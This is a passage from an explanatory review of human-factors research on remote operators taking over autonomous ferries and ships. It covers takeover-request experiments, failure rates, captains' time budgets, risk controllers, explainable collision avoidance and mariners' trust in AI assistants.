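Four of the seven tasks involve the ferry's system directly. If the data are late or the switch to manual control fails, even an operator who makes no mistakes can't prevent the collision.

The order of the tasks is less convincing. Cheng and colleagues place pressing the takeover button before the risk assessment, but an operator needs a rough idea of the risk to know that a takeover is necessary. Operators probably assess the situation twice, quickly before they press the button and more carefully once they have control.

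Their definition of a near miss is also unusual. It covers cases in which the ferry avoids a collision but has a problem with its manoeuvrability or control, which makes an accident on the next trip more likely. A ferry in good working order that misses a boat by half a metre counts as having passed safely. Anyone who wanted to learn from close calls would need to record such passages too.

### When no request comes

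The diagram has separate branches for scenarios with and without an alarm. In a requested takeover, the system detects that it can't handle the situation and alerts the operator. In an unrequested takeover, the system sends no request, perhaps because it hasn't detected its own failure, and the operator has to discover the problem. Cheng and colleagues note that the human error in both cases is a failure to take over, but the mechanism differs.

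If the ferry's software registers both boats as threats, it can send the operator a request. The operator then has to notice the request, work out which ferry it concerns if there are several, and respond in time.

If the software detects only the first boat, the ferry stops as designed and reports no fault. With no alarm to prompt them, the operator has to spot the second boat, realise that stopping is right for the first boat but wrong for the second, and overrule a system that seems to be working.

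Requests can therefore help only with problems that the system detects. A louder alarm would help only an operator who was sent a request and missed it. Requests may even make undetected problems harder to catch, since an operator who has received one before every previous takeover could reasonably take silence to mean that all is well. The MASS Code's fallback states have a similar weakness, because the ship's system must first detect that it has left its operational envelope.

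## How well do operators take over, and what helps them?

Researchers at NTNU put 32 people in charge of simulated copies of the ferry *milliAmpere2* to measure how much a takeover request helps and what else affects whether an operator steps in on time. Half of the participants were licensed navigators, and 11 of those 16 held a certificate with no limit on the size of ship. The other half regularly played video games. Cheng and colleagues then used the results to estimate how often operators fail.

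They worked in the university's Shore Control Lab, which Erik Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), describes as a full-scale prototype of a remote control centre. The screens showed traffic in the whole canal, a close-up of each ferry, and a main view for steering with a joystick. In each test, the ferry stopped for one boat and the participant had to take over before a second boat hit it.

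The researchers varied five factors, each at two levels. The table gives the levels and the p-value for each factor's effect on takeover time. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect, and Cheng and colleagues treated values below 0.05 as significant.

| Factor | Levels | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 20 or 60 seconds until the collision | below 0.0001 |
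| Warning | Takeover request on or off | 0.0072 |
| Task complexity | One ferry and fewer than ten other boats, or three ferries and fifteen boats | 0.0353 |
| Boredom | 5 or 30 minutes of watching beforehand | 0.1561 |
| Experience | Navigator or gamer | 0.9937 |

The effect of available time is partly built into the test. The researchers set the available time by moving the second boat's starting point, which at 5 knots works out at about 50 metres away for 20 seconds and 150 metres for 60. Only people given 60 seconds have time to look around before pressing the button, so a difference in takeover time doesn't by itself mean that either group did better. Judging that requires looking at who took over before the collision.

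### Who took over in time

Cheng and colleagues call a takeover timely if it came before the collision would have happened. These are the shares of timely takeovers:

| | One ferry, warning | One ferry, no warning | Three ferries, warning | Three ferries, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 seconds** | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| **60 seconds** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All operators who had a minute to act took over in time, even with three ferries and no warning, but none did under those conditions when they had only 20 seconds.

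If all the conditions count equally, the failure rates are:

One ferry: (0 + 25 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 6.25%

Three ferries: (25 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 31.25%

The second figure matches the 0.31 that Cheng and colleagues get from their Bayesian network. The same calculation gives 6.25% with a warning and 31.25% without one, so in this experiment having no warning did as much harm as having the harder task.

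Half of the tests left operators only 20 seconds, so neither figure is a forecast for a real control centre. If only one emergency in ten were that urgent and the rest left a minute, the failure rate would be about 6% with three ferries and about 1% with one. Before using these results, a company would have to find out how much time its own emergencies leave.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the extra ferries, because participants with three ferries had heavier traffic too. It supports the worry about one person supervising several ships, but it doesn't show how many one person can safely supervise.

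### In time, but too close

A takeover one second before a crash would still count as timely, so Cheng and colleagues also measured how far away the two boats were at the moment of takeover. They called a takeover adequate only if both boats were farther away than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, 15.4 metres. A boat travelling at 5 knots covers that distance in six seconds.

By this standard, the modelled probability of an adequate takeover is about 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. With 60 seconds, everyone took over in time, but almost a third did so with a boat already close. With 20 seconds, 62.5% of takeovers were timely, which implies that fewer than a third of those were also adequate.

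Participants did even worse at steering afterwards. The model gives a 12% probability of adequate steering, 75% of inadequate steering and 13% of failure. Steering counted as adequate only if participants stayed more than 15.4 metres from both boats and had a strategy for avoiding them. That may be a strict test in a narrow canal, where small boats could well pass closer than that every day. The measure also includes the boat the ferry had stopped for, so an operator who sensibly waited for it to pass might be rated lower for being near it.

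Some of the detailed results look like noise. Among people who managed to take over, the best distances came from those who had only 20 seconds and had watched for 30 minutes. Half of them kept both boats far enough away, compared with none of those who had 20 seconds and had watched for five minutes. This is probably because very few people were left in these groups, since anyone who had already been hit was no longer counted. A longer wait is unlikely to have made people better at steering.

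### Two papers from one experiment

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report much the same pattern in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Participants performed worse when they monitored three vessels, had only 20 seconds to take over, or lacked decision support. Gamers and navigators performed similarly. Longer monitoring made participants more bored but had only minor effects on their performance.

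Cheng and colleagues' paper is another analysis of the same people, so it doesn't independently confirm Veitch's findings. Cheng and colleagues write that their data come from a larger experiment in the Shore Control Lab, and they cite Veitch's paper for it. Both papers have 32 participants, the same two groups and the same time limits, and Cheng, Veitch, Utne and Ole Andreas Alsos co-wrote both.

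Cheng and colleagues describe the fifth factor as a takeover request, while Veitch and colleagues describe it as a decision support system. The difference matters to a designer because an alert to take over is much easier to build than a system that helps the operator decide what to do next.

The result on experience also changed before publication. In a preprint with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill made a difference in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, and that the difference favoured gamers. According to the published abstract, neither group excelled. With 16 people in each group, the safest reading is that the experiment showed no clear difference, which doesn't mean that none exists. Nor does it show that a gamer could replace a navigator, since the test involved a few minutes with a small ferry and a joystick, which is familiar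 to gamers.

### How far 32 people can take us

Veitch (2023) lists 32 trials in the public dataset's record, one per participant, each covering two scenarios. If the trials were spread evenly over the eight conditions in the table of timely takeovers, each condition had four, and one participant's failure would change a result by 25 percentage points. On that assumption, the table contains six failures. However, Cheng and colleagues mention ten sessions in which the collision came before the takeover, and they don't explain the difference. The second scenario may account for it.

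They also ran 25 significance tests, five factors against five measures of performance. About one would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. Chance is unlikely to explain the strong effects of available time and the warning, but the effect of task complexity (p = 0.0353) is less certain.

Two of the five measures come from interviews, in which participants said whether they had noticed the danger in advance and whether they had a strategy. None of the factors, not even the warning, had a significant effect on noticing the danger. Cheng and colleagues doubt the interview data and want more objective measures.

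I'm most cautious about the result on boredom. According to high reliability management, quiet periods breed complacency, but 30 minutes is short compared with the six-hour watches of dynamic positioning operators. The researchers also told participants to keep monitoring the screens and made sure that they could see and hear the takeover request. That was a reasonable way to isolate the takeover, but it removed much of the inattention that makes boredom dangerous. In Veitch's account, each participant also had a requested takeover before the unrequested one, which reminded them that things could go wrong. An operator on an ordinary night shift wouldn't have that reminder.

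Even so, boredom significantly affected how far away the boats were at takeover and whether people had a strategy. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable side activities to keep them alert, as some researchers recommend for drivers of automated cars. In a shore control centre, the activity would have to be easy to drop, or it would distract operators when they were asked to take over.

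Newer studies address some of these limits. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five experts each played a captain responsible for ten ferries and overrode a real vessel during a sea trial. Five people can show what is confusing about a control desk, but they are too few to estimate an error rate. Murai (2026), in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, describes an experiment in which a captain monitors four vessels while wearing a heart monitor and an eye tracker, which can record where the captain looked without relying on memory. But the experiment replays recorded voyages, so it is better suited to studying how people watch than how they take over.

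### Three minutes to reach the bridge

The canal times don't carry over to merchant shipping, because a large ship can't stop within seconds as a canal ferry can. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 captains about a kind of takeover that already happens on merchant ships. When a junior officer calls the captain to the bridge, the captain has to take command of a ship that others have been running, often without knowing what is wrong.

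The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their estimates had almost no correlation with their experience. In the most stressful call they could remember, they took an average of 3.1 minutes and had an average of 8.1 minutes available. That left five minutes to act on average, but some captains put their emergency response at as much as ten minutes, longer than the average time available.

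These times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console doesn't have to make. But the captain finds an officer there who can explain what has happened. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains called the officer's handover effective, while only 18 said the same of the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment, and 11 called the alarms ineffective. An operator ashore who takes over from software would have only messages and alarms, at least at first.

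The figures come from memory, and a captain may not recall a frightening few minutes accurately. The sample is also a tiny fraction of the world's captains. Still, it's useful to compare the time people need with the time they have. Twenty seconds was too short for many participants in the canal, while three minutes might be plenty on the open sea and far too long in a harbour. Cheng and colleagues also want researchers to establish how long operators need in each type of situation, and how often they should update their knowledge of a ship they aren't steering.

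### Warnings, and ships that buy time

Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed 100 studies on the transparency of autonomous ships and found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. A warning is the simplest aid at such moments, and in the canal it helped the busiest operators most. When operators had 20 seconds to take over, a warning raised timely takeovers from none to 75% with three ferries to watch, and from 75% to 100% with one. This makes sense because someone watching three ferries first has to find out which one is in trouble, and a warning can show them.

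But a warning comes only once the dangerous situation exists. Utne has worked on ships that act earlier. In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, Johansen and Utne (2022) connect an online risk model to the ship's control system, where a "supervisory risk controller" weighs the estimated risk against operating costs. In their case study, the controller could change the ship's speed, which machinery was running and how the ship was controlled.

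The speed may be the most important of these for a supervisor ashore. A ship doing 12 knots, one nautical mile from a channel that its software can't handle, will arrive in five minutes. If the operator needs three minutes to understand the situation, as the captains did, that leaves two for everything else. At 6 knots the ship takes ten minutes, which leaves seven. Slowing down helps less when the danger is another vessel, as in the canal, where the ferry had already stopped.

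*Human-autonomy collaboration in supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2024) discusses the operator's role. The idea that the operator and the ship's system both control risk during a voyage goes back to Utne's work in 2017. The operator does most of this at low levels of autonomy, and the system does most of it at high levels. An operator who can see the ship's risk estimate can notice trouble building and prepare to take over before any alarm. They might also postpone a task on another ship.

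Utne points out in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) that a ship's level of autonomy can change during a voyage. The operator's job changes with it. An operator who doesn't notice the change could wait for the ship to act while the ship waits for a command. A controller that changes modes to reduce risk therefore also has to make the change obvious to the operator.

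The 2022 case study tested whether the controller chose well as conditions changed along a route. It didn't test whether people take over better when they can see a risk estimate, but an experiment like the one in the canal could. If the risk model relies on the same sensors as the navigation software, a boat that the sensors miss won't raise the risk estimate.

### Explaining a manoeuvre

An operator who has noticed a problem still has to judge whether the ship's proposed manoeuvre is good. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried to help operators do this by giving them contrastive explanations, which show why the software chose one manoeuvre over another.

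Their collision-avoidance software gives each possible route penalty points for things such as collision risk, breaking the traffic rules and straying from the planned course, then picks the route with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it compares that route with the original one and with an alternative, such as slowing down. For each comparison, it shows the one item where the chosen route does best, in terms a navigator would use, such as how far apart the ships will pass.

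Suppose the chosen route scores 2 for collision risk and 3 for straying, a total of 5, and the original route scores 9 and 0. The explanation will mention collision risk, where the chosen route is better by 7, but not straying, where the original route is better by 3. Showing one reason keeps the screen simple, but the operator sees only a reason to agree, although their job is to catch the cases in which they should disagree.

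Four experienced deck officers tried the system on videos of four encounters. They generally found the explanations useful, especially for understanding the software's reasoning, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues conclude that it may be best to show explanations on demand or only in certain situations.

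In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four officers rejected the software's manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the traffic rules. The software couldn't do that, so a better explanation of its reasoning wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

The officers could pause and rewind the videos, and the software had the exact position of every other vessel. The study also had no group without explanations. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an operator with 20 seconds would read an explanation, or whether the explanation would help them spot an error.

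### What mariners expect from an assistant

Operators may not use help they distrust, and may become careless if they trust it too much. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students about a simulated collision-avoidance assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or watch officers.

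Participants were open to the technology but cautious. They tended to reject statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, and were neutral on statements that they could trust it. Older and more experienced participants were not significantly more anxious about technology or less trusting. Most said the assistant hadn't changed what they intended to do.

Some of the people who would have to work with the system thought it could give young officers confidence or save time. Others feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves, or that faulty sensors and false GPS signals would produce bad advice. One wrote that the watch officer "would stop thinking by himself". Researchers also worry about complacency and lost skills.

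Trust was about equally high in a simple encounter and in a crowded one. The participants may have had a settled opinion of the assistant, but they also had no reason to change it, because the assistant was right every time. Jirak and colleagues want operators to have calibrated trust, which means relying on the assistant when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To test for that, researchers would have to give operators an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes and count how many they catch.
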